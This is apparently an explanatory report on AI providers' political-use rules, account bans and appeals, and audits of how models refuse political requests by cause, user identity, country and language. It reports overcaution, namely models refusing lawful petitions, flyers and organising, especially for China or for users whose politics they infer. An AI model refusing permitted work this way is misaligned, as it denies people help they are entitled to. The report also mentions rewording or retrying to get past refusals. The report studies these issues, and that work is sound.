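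A year earlier, OpenAI had objected to how FiscalNote, a Washington company, described VoterVoice, a product that helps well-funded interests send officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages. It did not object to FiscalNote's SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company’s pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. In that case, OpenAI's decision was good for small groups. But Dean.Bot and VoterVoice were both named products with companies behind them, and a campaign that pastes ChatGPT's text into its own mailing software is much harder to notice.

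Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, mostly warnings or, for some repeat violators, bans. The violations it found among US election conversations mainly involved campaigning, which Anthropic now allows if it is honest, so some of those users may have received a warning for work that would be fine today. A hundred actions is very few for a year with so many large elections, but it is hard to say whether enforcement was light or violations were rare without knowing how many Anthropic missed.

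Most of the cases that companies publicised in 2026 involved covert foreign operations. OpenAI's October bans concerned operations in Russia and Iran. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had acted against foreign-run networks that used AI to fabricate news. The published cases are a poor guide to who gets banned, because companies choose which cases to write up and have little reason to publicise closing an honest local group's account.

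### Could OpenAI treat opponents of data centres fairly?

In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary American families. The other criticised President Trump's tariffs (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026).

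OpenAI banned the first cluster for covert coordination. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they uploaded a document on how to influence public opinion and set up social media accounts that would evade detection. If OpenAI's description is correct, any rule against deception would justify the ban, even though some of the posts were accurate. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted that the campaign used facts that "happen to be true".

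OpenAI has a stake in the dispute over data centres because it needs them to train and run its models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* calls the wider dispute "a legitimate debate". As Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) points out, OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had meaningfully reached people outside its own network or changed public opinion. Novaknown also cites a national survey from June and July in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in March, and opposition that widespread doesn't depend on a few fake accounts.

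Even so, the announcement could hurt real opponents. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected it to fuel claims by Republicans and pro-AI voices that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the announcement echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. Residents who complain about their power bills at county meetings may now have to explain that they aren't part of a Chinese campaign.

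Suppose the resident's group then asks ChatGPT for a comic strip about data centres and electricity bills. The banned accounts also asked for comic strips. If a member of the group writes prompts in Chinese and asks for answers in English, the account shares another feature with the banned ones, even though nobody in the group is pretending to be someone else. There is no evidence that OpenAI has closed such a group's account, but its rules would let it do so without alleging deception. If the group uses ChatGPT to write to county commissioners about a planning decision, it is probably breaking the ban on lobbying, and so are people who use it to write in favour of the data centre. If OpenAI acts against only some of the many people who break the ban, it has wide discretion over which ones.

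Outsiders could run a matched-pair test by asking ChatGPT many times for the same leaflets for and against a data centre, then comparing how often it refuses each side. Bans are harder to check, because only OpenAI can see the prompts and account records. To make a check possible, OpenAI would have to disclose how many accounts it investigated on each side of the dispute, including those it cleared. An independent reviewer could then take a sample of closed accounts, with the users' views on data centres blacked out, and judge whether the evidence of deception was good enough. If the reviewer overturned far more bans on opponents than on supporters, that would suggest uneven enforcement. A count of bans alone would prove little, since one side may have run more covert operations.

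### Acting on suspicion, and what appeals can fix

Since November, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to act on suspected violations. Because violations are rare, even a fairly accurate detection system could flag many more honest users than guilty ones.

In the October sample, about 14,400 of the 250,000 conversations touched on politics or social issues, and only about five broke the election rules. An automated system that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 144 false flags, or 29 for every real violation. Staff could clear most of these on review, but if Anthropic acted on the flags alone, nearly everyone affected would be innocent.

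Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Banned users can ask for a review, and Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans between January and June. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with politics, since the total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

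Just over a tenth of appeals succeeded, but there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many people who didn't appeal were presumably spammers or fraudsters who knew why they had lost access. Others may have been innocent and given up or opened an account elsewhere. If even 1% of unappealed bans were mistakes, about 110,000 accounts would have been wrongly closed, more than twice the number Anthropic restored. The company does not break these figures down by cause, country or language, so a movement can't use them to check whether it has been treated unfairly.

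The figures also predate the switch to acting on suspicion. The totals for the second half of 2026 will cover only about seven weeks of the new wording. OpenAI also accepts appeals but doesn't appear to publish a comparable count.

Both companies offer appeals to people who have lost access to an account, which does little for most of the people in the Post's story. A campaigner who still has an account but gets a refusal can reword the request, try again or give up.

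### Who gains from patchy enforcement?

Users can often get past a refusal by trying again. If a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one full answer. After ten attempts the chance is 89%. This favors people who know that a refusal may be due to chance and who don't mind ignoring it. People who think the refusal is final, or who worry about losing their account, stop after the first attempt.

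Patchy enforcement slows down personal messages more than mass emails, which favours organisations that already have a large mailing list. A party that wants to send the same donation email to a million people needs ChatGPT to write it only once. The tenants' association from the earlier example wants 500 different texts, and at the same refusal rate it would need about 2,500 attempts to get them one at a time, which would take days and might well trigger a filter.

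Consultants can help a campaign get round the remaining restrictions. They know which wording tends to work, and they can ask for general fundraising language, then add the lines about mothers by hand. A campaign can also pass the work to an outside group. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant and former Meta executive, compared AI material to negative advertising, which candidates often leave to such groups because voters dislike it. The consultants in the Post's report expected more of this as Election Day approached. A neighbourhood group that can't afford a consultant and has no allied super PAC must either obey the rule or break it under its own name.

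A campaign that obeys the rules is also at a greater disadvantage when its opponents break them. Harbath told the Post that people on the left were starting to ask why they weren't using AI if the right was. The filings don't establish that the right breaks the rules more often, and the Republican National Committee's $9,700 is a tiny sum for a national party. But a campaign can feel that it is falling behind without proof, and if enough campaigns decide that everyone else is cheating, those still following OpenAI's rule will mainly be the ones most afraid of losing their accounts.

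## Do models refuse some causes more than others?

If a model refuses to help some causes more than others, some movements lose a tool that their opponents still have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested whether their own models treat left and right alike, and Anthropic reported nearly even results in April 2026. Independent auditors have mostly measured how much models refuse overall or how answers change with the user's politics, and neither measure shows which causes get less help.

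### Measuring a refusal gap

Suppose a tester writes 200 matched pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same thing, such as a leaflet or a speech, once for tenants who want a cap on rents and once for landlords who oppose it. The model refuses 30 of the tenants' requests and 20 of the landlords'. The refusal rates are 15% and 10%, so the refusal gap, the difference between them, is 5 percentage points.

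Chance could produce a gap of that size, so the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, the margin on either side would be 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200), or about 6.5 points, and the interval would run from −1.5 to 11.5 points. That interval includes zero, so the model might be treating the two sides alike.

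That formula ignores the pairing, though. Suppose the model refused both requests in 15 pairs, only the tenants' request in another 15, only the landlords' in 5, and neither in 165. The gap is still (15 − 5)/200, or 5 points, but accounting for the pairing narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 9.3 points, because refusals of both requests in a pair cancel out. This gives the tester some evidence of a gap, though the true gap could be under one point.

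The tester would need about 690 unrelated requests per cause to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap at these refusal rates. About 310 pairs would be enough if the answers overlap as much as they did here. If the model refused about half of all requests, the tester would need nearly 1,600 unrelated requests per cause. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many requests or pairs in each case.

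The test requests also have to differ from one another. Sending ten requests 69 times each produces 690 answers, but the tester learns little about how the model handles campaigners' other requests. Testing many causes at once also raises the risk of false positives. If a tester compares 20 pairs of causes and the model treats all of them equally, there is still a 64% chance that at least one gap will look statistically significant. Before publishing a list of the causes a model treats worst, the tester should check it with new requests.

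### The choice of pairs can decide the result

Suppose a climate group wants a flyer for a sit-in at an oil company's headquarters. A tester could pair that request with one for a flyer for oil workers planning a sit-in at a climate charity, or with one for a flyer for a rally in favour of drilling. If the model is more likely to refuse requests about sit-ins, whatever the cause, only the second pair will show a difference in refusals. The second pair may be closer to what the two movements really ask for, but the difference would be due to the tactic rather than the cause.

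Paired requests can also give misleading results when one side of a question is much harder to defend. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) turned 50 headlines from June 2025 into 264 questions and asked four models to write social media posts arguing "yes" and "no" to each. None of the models refused any request. But when asked for a "no" post, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time. Grok 4 did so 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3%. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT-4o wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and V3 13%.

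The models deflected on a large scale, and a count of refusals would have missed all of it. This is weaker evidence of political bias, because of how the questions were written. One asked whether event organisers should always prioritise the safety of people attending, so the "no" post had to argue against always putting safety first. The researchers had also told the models that wrote the questions to take each headline's premise for granted. A "no" post therefore often had to attack that premise, which may partly explain why models switched sides more often on "no" posts.

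Some of the switches concerned real movements. When asked to write a post arguing that the Free Palestine Movement's ideology endangers public safety, Grok did, but DeepSeek instead praised the movement for standing up for justice and human rights. But the topic results are based on very few questions. GPT-4o switched sides on four of five "no" posts about free speech, so one different answer would have changed that rate by 20 percentage points.

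Even the choice of words can affect a test. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models the same policy questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. The study measured opinions rather than refusals, but refusal tests written entirely in one side's vocabulary could easily have a similar problem.

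### Tone, length and caveats

A model may also refuse two causes equally often but give one of them more help. For example, it might write a confident 300-word letter for landlords who oppose rent control, but give tenants who support it 120 words followed by a paragraph on why many economists dislike the policy. A tester could compare the lengths and count the caveats, but counting them takes some judgement because a caveat may correct a false figure in the request.

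A more practical measure would be to give each letter to supporters of its cause and time how long they take to make it usable. Deleting a caveat takes a few seconds, but a half-hearted argument may have to be rewritten from the start. For a volunteer with two free hours, that can be nearly as bad as a refusal.

### The companies marked their own models

In its main test of political balance, Anthropic gives a model paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and assesses whether it engages with both equally well. A model that wrote a long defence of one side and a single sentence for the other would score poorly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

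Those are good scores, and a large, consistent bias against the left or right on the topics tested would probably have lowered them. But Anthropic didn't break them down by topic in its announcement, so a movement can't tell whether the few lost points were spread across many subjects or concentrated on a handful that includes its own.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that for its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants, and graded the answers for bias. This can show whether loaded questions from one side bias the model's answers more than loaded questions from the other. It is less useful for testing whether two campaigns that ask for the same kind of leaflet get equally good ones.

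Each company graded its own models and decided what counted as a fair answer. Both tests use single exchanges, so they miss any bias that builds up during a conversation. Anthropic has at least published its method and prompts, which lets critics rerun the test or add causes the company left out. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. One of them is The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that has criticised AI companies, including Anthropic, for vague rules on speech.

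### Independent audits mostly measure total refusals

SpeechMap, a public project that asks models to write contentious speech, sorts the responses into complete, evasive and denied. In a 2026 update, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 29% of the requests, or 36% when it reasoned before answering. The same model scored 96% on Anthropic's test of balance. The two results are compatible because the prompts differ and a model that refuses both sides at the same rate has no refusal gap.

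By then SpeechMap had collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models, old and new. About 64% were complete, 28% were denials and 7% were evasive. Completion rates varied widely between models, and even between modes of the same model. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of requests in its reasoning mode but only 62.6% without it, so two campaigners using what looks like the same product could get very different results. Some of the requests are deliberately offensive, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a model refuses too much.

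SpeechMap's scores also depend on which AI model grades the responses. When the project replaced its grader, Sonnet 4.6's completion score fell from 34.9% to 29.0%, even though the responses were the same. That drop is larger than the 5-point gap in the worked example. Using the same grader for both causes would make a comparison safer, but only if the grader was equally strict with each.

SpeechMap's headline scores don't measure gaps between causes, but the project publishes its data, so other researchers could calculate them. SpeechMap reports that xAI responded to a low score by changing a model's system prompt. Grok 4 Fast had scored about 78%, well below xAI's usual level. After the change, xAI asked for a new test, and the model scored 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. A provider can therefore remove many refusals without retraining a model.

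In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech ran a smaller audit, sending eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*). Some requests asked for the arguments behind a position, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Topics included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the war in Ukraine. The researchers counted a reply that contradicted the request as a refusal. The table shows the share of requests each model accepted.

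| Model | Arguments (24 requests) | Facebook posts (40 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4 explained every position it was asked about but refused to write 17 of the 40 posts requested. These refusals hurt groups that need to win over the public, as new movements usually do, more than groups such as think tanks, which can do a lot with a list of arguments. The requests for explanations and for posts did not match one to one, so some of the difference may be due to their subjects.

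The audit is too small to rank models that scored close together. GPT-5 accepted four more requests for posts than Claude did, and the researchers sent each request only once. The evidence for improvement over time is stronger. When the think tank ran a similar exercise in February 2024, Anthropic's model accepted none of the Facebook posts and Google's accepted 33%. The later test used more prompts, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain Anthropic's increase from 0% to 58%.

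The Future of Free Speech published its 2025 scores by model and type of request but not by side, although many of the topics had two sides. Its 2024 report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, noted that chatbots were generally willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other. The report described this evidence as anecdotal, and all the models involved are now old.

### Does it matter who is asking?

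A model can answer the same request differently depending on what the user has disclosed about themselves. Timoneda tested this in 2026 with 7,500 scripted conversations on six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most conversations, the user revealed a political position over several messages, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer.

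Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, but Timoneda's estimates imply that it refused strong conservatives about 12 percentage points more often than strong liberals. Mistral's model showed a gap of about 24 points in the same direction, and Grok showed no gap. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. The models therefore differ in which users they answer, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

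Timoneda counts as a refusal any answer that lays out both sides without choosing one, though a provider may want that kind of answer on abortion. Getting an answer isn't always an advantage, since Claude agreed with some of the conservatives and disagreed with others. But the user's politics affected whether Claude answered, which is hard to justify. According to Timoneda, neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness explains how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

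The pattern also varied by topic and version. Claude refused 96% of the time on Catalan independence, whatever the user believed. On abortion, xAI's Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

GPT-3.5 refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the user's politics, according to *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024). The study ran more than 225,000 conversations, each opening with a short biography of the user followed by a sensitive request. GPT-3.5 refused conservative-leaning requests 44% of the time when the biography presented the user as conservative and 76% when it presented the user as liberal. For liberal-leaning requests, the rates were 40% for liberals and 68% for conservatives.

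These gaps of 32 and 28 points are large, but the refusal rates are not typical, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others. They also had ChatGPT write the biographies, five for each group, and it stereotyped some groups. Still, the model reacted to surprisingly weak clues. It tended to treat users as more conservative if they supported an American football team whose real fans were more conservative, and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of most other teams.

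A model that behaves like this helps people argue for what their side already believes, but hinders anyone building a coalition. For example, a conservative hunter who wants to persuade other hunters to support wetland protection would be more likely to be refused than a liberal city dweller with the same request. A left-wing union organiser who wants to practise answering a right-wing colleague's objections would also be more likely to be refused.

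Newer models still adapt to the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave ten models 2,700 user profiles and found that stated ideology changed the models' positions far more than race, gender, age or education did. Liberal profiles moved every model with enough data towards liberal positions, and conservative profiles had the opposite effect.

There is less evidence on refusals. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused 29.8% of conversations when asked directly about politics. These refusals don't show that the user's identity made a difference, because chance alone would lead the model to refuse some users and answer others on the same topic. It refused all three test users on only three of 38 topics, but if it had refused 29.8% of conversations at random, it would have refused all three on about one topic.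 When users argued a point instead of asking for the model's view, Llama and the other models almost never refused.

These newer studies mostly test what opinions models express. Li and colleagues asked for arguments and policy proposals, which are closer to what a campaign needs. It is unclear whether a current model would still refuse the hunter's request.

### Divisions other than left and right

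Most of this evidence concerns the left-right spectrum, usually as Americans understand it. Many movements don't fit on it. A campaign to save a village school may have supporters from every party, and a secession movement can split both the left and the right.

Audits of fringe views have mainly covered false or hateful ones. Timoneda found that five of the six systems gave consistent answers on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. But a cause can be unpopular without being false or hateful. To test how models treat such causes, auditors could compare the help given to groups that want similar things but have very different levels of support, such as campaigners for a slightly higher land tax and campaigners who want to replace all other taxes with one. If a model wrote a good leaflet for the first group and a sceptical essay for the second, it would be favouring the mainstream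 even if it treated left and right equally.

These audits don't seem to have tested whether models treat an established party differently from a new movement. A model's training data includes thousands of speeches by a large party and perhaps nothing by a group founded last month. The model may write better material for the party without refusing anyone, or it may treat an unfamiliar name as a possible fake. A tester could give the model the same one-page manifesto under a famous party's name, an obscure party's name and an invented one. If the obscure party does as badly as the invented one, the model probably favours names that are common in its training data, but if only the invented party does badly, the model is more likely to be treating that name as a fake.

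Researchers have studied domestic and foreign causes more, though usually as part of a broader test. The 2025 think-tank audit included requests about Marine Le Pen and Jair Bolsonaro, but its scores don't separate them from requests about American politics. Experiments that vary the country show differences. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that models refused requests for critical flyers and poems 14% of the time for permissive countries and 34% for restrictive ones, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* What counts as foreign is harder to decide, because a land dispute in Kenya is domestic to the Kenyan who asks for a leaflet but foreign to the American company that trained the model.

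### Are some causes' requests closer to violence?

Providers can fairly reply that models refuse some movements more often because those movements make riskier requests, such as for blockade plans or the home addresses of laboratory staff.

A tester can check whether refusals depend on the cause or on the risk of the request by varying the two separately. Suppose farmers and animal-rights activists both ask a model for flyers for a permitted march and for plans to block a road. If the model refuses 3% of the flyer requests and 40% of the road-blocking requests from each group, its refusals depend on risk rather than cause. But if it refuses 3% of the farmers' flyer requests and 15% of the activists', risk can't explain the difference. About 90 flyer requests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

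Some people in the movement have threatened scientists, so a provider might argue that the activists' name is a warning sign. The threats are a fair reason to be careful with home addresses, but not to refuse to put the time and place of a legal march on a flyer. The tester could repeat the flyer request for a group in the same movement with a long peaceful record. If the model still refuses, it is probably reacting to the whole cause rather than to one group's history.

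A tester working with real requests could remove the names of the causes, have people from both sides rate how risky each request is, and then compare the model's refusal rates across causes for requests with the same rating. Both sides need to take part because raters from only one side might see a threat in their opponents' ordinary slogans.

Existing tests give some reason to doubt that violence explains every gap in refusal rates. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes experiments that use only lawful, nonviolent requests and vary the political target and the potential for collective action. The Oversight Board's chart *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) shows that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence, regardless of the country. They were much less consistent when asked for flyers and poems.

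## Do refusals depend on the language or the government concerned?

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Menglin Liu, Yao Yu, Tong Wu and Ge Shi tested ten models. The Chinese models refused 86% of political requests about China and 24% of the same requests about foreign democracies. The American models refused far fewer requests overall, but nearly all of their refusals also concerned China. For example, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted the names of Chinese cities and left the activity the same, Kimi declined and pointed them to official channels.

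The effect of language is less consistent. Some models refuse much more in one language than in another, but the language with the most refusals differs from model to model.

### Why a government might fear organisers more than critics

The study takes its theory from research on Chinese social media. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. They found that censors targeted collective action and were no more likely to remove posts attacking the state, its leaders or its policies than other posts. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, censors removed about 80% of posts during collective-action events, whether they criticised or supported the government, and about 10% of posts on other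 topics.

Some criticism is useful to rulers, because an angry post about a corrupt mayor may alert the central government to a problem it did not know about. A post that gives a time and place to gather is more dangerous to them, because most people will join a protest only if they expect others to come, and a public call gives them a reason to expect it. On this theory, even a rally in favour of the government is risky, because its organisers could hold another for a different cause.

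If Chinese models reflect the same priorities, they are likely to refuse more requests about China than about other countries. They are also likely to refuse requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with stating opinions, even when the organisers support the government. A model that is cautious about politics in general would probably refuse requests about China and other countries at similar rates.

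### What the researchers asked for

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests about 18 policies, such as a minimum wage, voter ID and rules for online speech. Each policy appeared in 12 versions, which combined three features:

- the user wanted either to organise others, for example in a strike, petition or boycott, or to research and write something alone
- the user either supported or opposed the government's policy
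- the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place

Only the two cities and the name of the government changed between settings. A user might be planning a minimum-wage strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. Every request concerned lawful, nonviolent activity. Another 12 requests covered nonpolitical activities such as blood drives and tree planting.

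The researchers sent all of these in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models. Two AI reviewers labeled the refusals. Human coders checked a sample of 480 answers and agreed with the AI labels almost every time. The researchers added no system prompt of their own, so the companies' consumer apps may behave differently.

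| Share of political requests refused | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Researching and writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models' refusal rates for China and for the foreign democracies differed by 62 percentage points, far too much to be due to chance. Their refusal rates for the fictional places were similar to those for the foreign democracies, so the mention of a place alone doesn't explain the difference.

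Changing the country can also change the real risk. All the organising requests described the action as lawful, but a model might still treat an independent strike as less likely to be legal in Wuhan than in Lyon, or more likely to get the user arrested. That could explain some refusals to help organise, but it is a poor explanation for refusing to help write an opinion piece in favour of a government policy.

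### Organising against opinion

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points when a request involved organising others, and by 15 when it opposed the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise others in support of a policy, but only 41.7% of requests to write individually against one. These results fit the theory so far. A model that simply protected the government from criticism would have refused the second kind of request more often.

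The 41.7% fits it less well, because the censors whom King and colleagues studied left most criticism alone. At least three of the four Chinese models could tell criticism from organising, but their refusals didn't follow that distinction closely. To test this, the researchers gave the models the same requests in Chinese and asked only for a label. Three models correctly labelled solo criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label 85% of the requests to organise in China.

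Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may be acting out of caution. A Chinese company may face a penalty if its model helps with something forbidden, but loses little more than one user's goodwill if the model refuses something the authorities would have tolerated. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment observed only the models' answers, not the companies' decisions.

The effect of organising also varied widely between the four companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but DeepSeek refused organising requests slightly less often than solo ones. DeepSeek's refusals depended mainly on the country, and it had the widest gap between China and the foreign democracies, at 79 points.

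The results for non-political requests are another reason for caution. Requests for help organising a blood drive or similar event raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 8 percentage points, or two extra refusals in 24. The effect was nearly 19 points larger for political organising, but after accounting for there being only four models, a difference that large had a 26% probability of arising by chance. The evidence that these models react to China is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese models in general single out political organising.

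### American models also refuse to help people organise in China

The four American models refused 67 of the 864 political requests they received. The rates in the table imply that at least 64 of those 67 were requests to organise something in China. The models received 144 such requests in total, so they refused about 45% of them. They refused none of the matching requests about foreign democracies.

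The study's estimates imply that the American models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against a Chinese government policy, but a little under a quarter of requests to organise in support of one. An activist in Chengdu who manages to open an account with an American provider may therefore still get no help with a peaceful petition, while an activist in Toronto gets a full plan.

The study reports these results for the American models as a group. Each model received 36 requests to organise in China, so at least two must have refused some, but the other two may have refused none.

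It is not clear why American models would do this. Chinese rules don't bind the companies' services elsewhere. The models may have learned in training to avoid endangering users, and organising in China can be dangerous. But a refusal for that reason takes the decision away from the person who would bear the risk. The model could instead explain the danger and help. The Oversight Board's tests showed a similar pattern for restrictive countries.

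### The weak result

Comparing Chinese and American models as groups produced much less convincing evidence. For this test, the researchers matched 58 actually harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and censoring the press, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as computer crime.

The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the harmful political requests and the American models refused 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, which might suggest that Chinese models are especially strict about politics.

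With only eight models, though, one or two unusual ones can create such a difference. The researchers tried all 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, and 17 produced a difference at least as large as the real one. That gives a p-value of 0.243, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also depended on which American models they included. Without GPT-4o, the difference fell to 16.8 points. Also removing Gemini, which had refused only 20.7% of the harmful political requests, reduced it to −0.9 points.

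This test therefore doesn't show that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. Even if it did, refusing to help rig an election would be a point in their favour. Rewording a request also sometimes got past a refusal, so a determined user may still get help from a model with a high refusal rate.

### Wrong answers and missing facts

Differences between countries are easier to find when questions concern subjects that a government is known to censor. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan, DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM refused 60%, 36%, 32%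 and 10% of the time, respectively. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models refused less often on 30 less sensitive topics, where the gap between the two groups of models was also much smaller. General caution or weaker technology would probably have affected both sets of questions, so they probably don't explain the gap on sensitive topics. But these models date from 2023 and early 2025, and they were tested only on requests for information, which differ from requests for help with organizing, such as making a flyer for a protest.

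Some of the answers were worse than refusals, because a student who gets a confident but false answer may not know to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

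A model can also answer accurately but leave out something important. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed what 14 models wrote about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted an omission when a model left out something significant, such as a crime or a contribution to human rights, that at least 80% of the models' answers mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such information. So did Claude and the Russian YandexGPT, though all three tended to write shorter answers, which have less room for these details. The results on China rest on little data, because the models agreed on something significant for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures.

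Noels and colleagues tested models from late 2024, so their refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese political figures, and the two Russian models when asked about Russian ones. A company in a democracy can also be most cautious about politics close to home. Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries.

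In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on prompts that were sensitive in China and on AI-written versions of them for the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. The models refused the Chinese and Russian versions most and the American and French ones least. The paper concludes that refusals do not differ between countries, but only the ranking of the models stayed the same: those that refused a lot for one country also refused a lot for the others.

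Their rewriting also changed more than place names, so their comparison between countries is weaker than the one by Liu and colleagues. Their claim that Llama 3.1 8B actively censors political topics has even weaker support. When they asked the model whether it could answer questions on a topic, it refused 27% of the time, but that figure excludes the 87% of its answers that they classed as failures, such as irrelevant text.

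### The same request in another language

Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising raised refusals by about 29 points, much as it had in English. But the gap between China and the foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to roughly 20.

The gap is smaller in Chinese partly because the models deflected more. In Chinese, 23% of their answers to political requests hedged heavily or gave only part of the help, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points, still only about half the gap in English. The researchers have not finished checking the Chinese labels, so the exact figures may change. An auditor who tested these models only in English, or who counted only open refusals, would miss much of what a Chinese-speaking user experiences. The user might not notice the deflection either,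 because a partial plan with some advice about official channels can look like the best the model can do.

American models' answers can also shift with the language. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that 19 models' portrayals of political figures differed by language and by the model's region of origin. These are differences in slant rather than refusals, but slant may matter more to a movement that wants a fair account of its leader.

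The best-known example of refusals that depend on language is Google's Bard. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared Bard, ChatGPT and Bing Chat on political questions about Russia. Bard refused 90% of the questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19% when asked in English. People who depended on Russian therefore got less help in questioning Russia's leader than people who could use English. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so these figures don't describe any current product.

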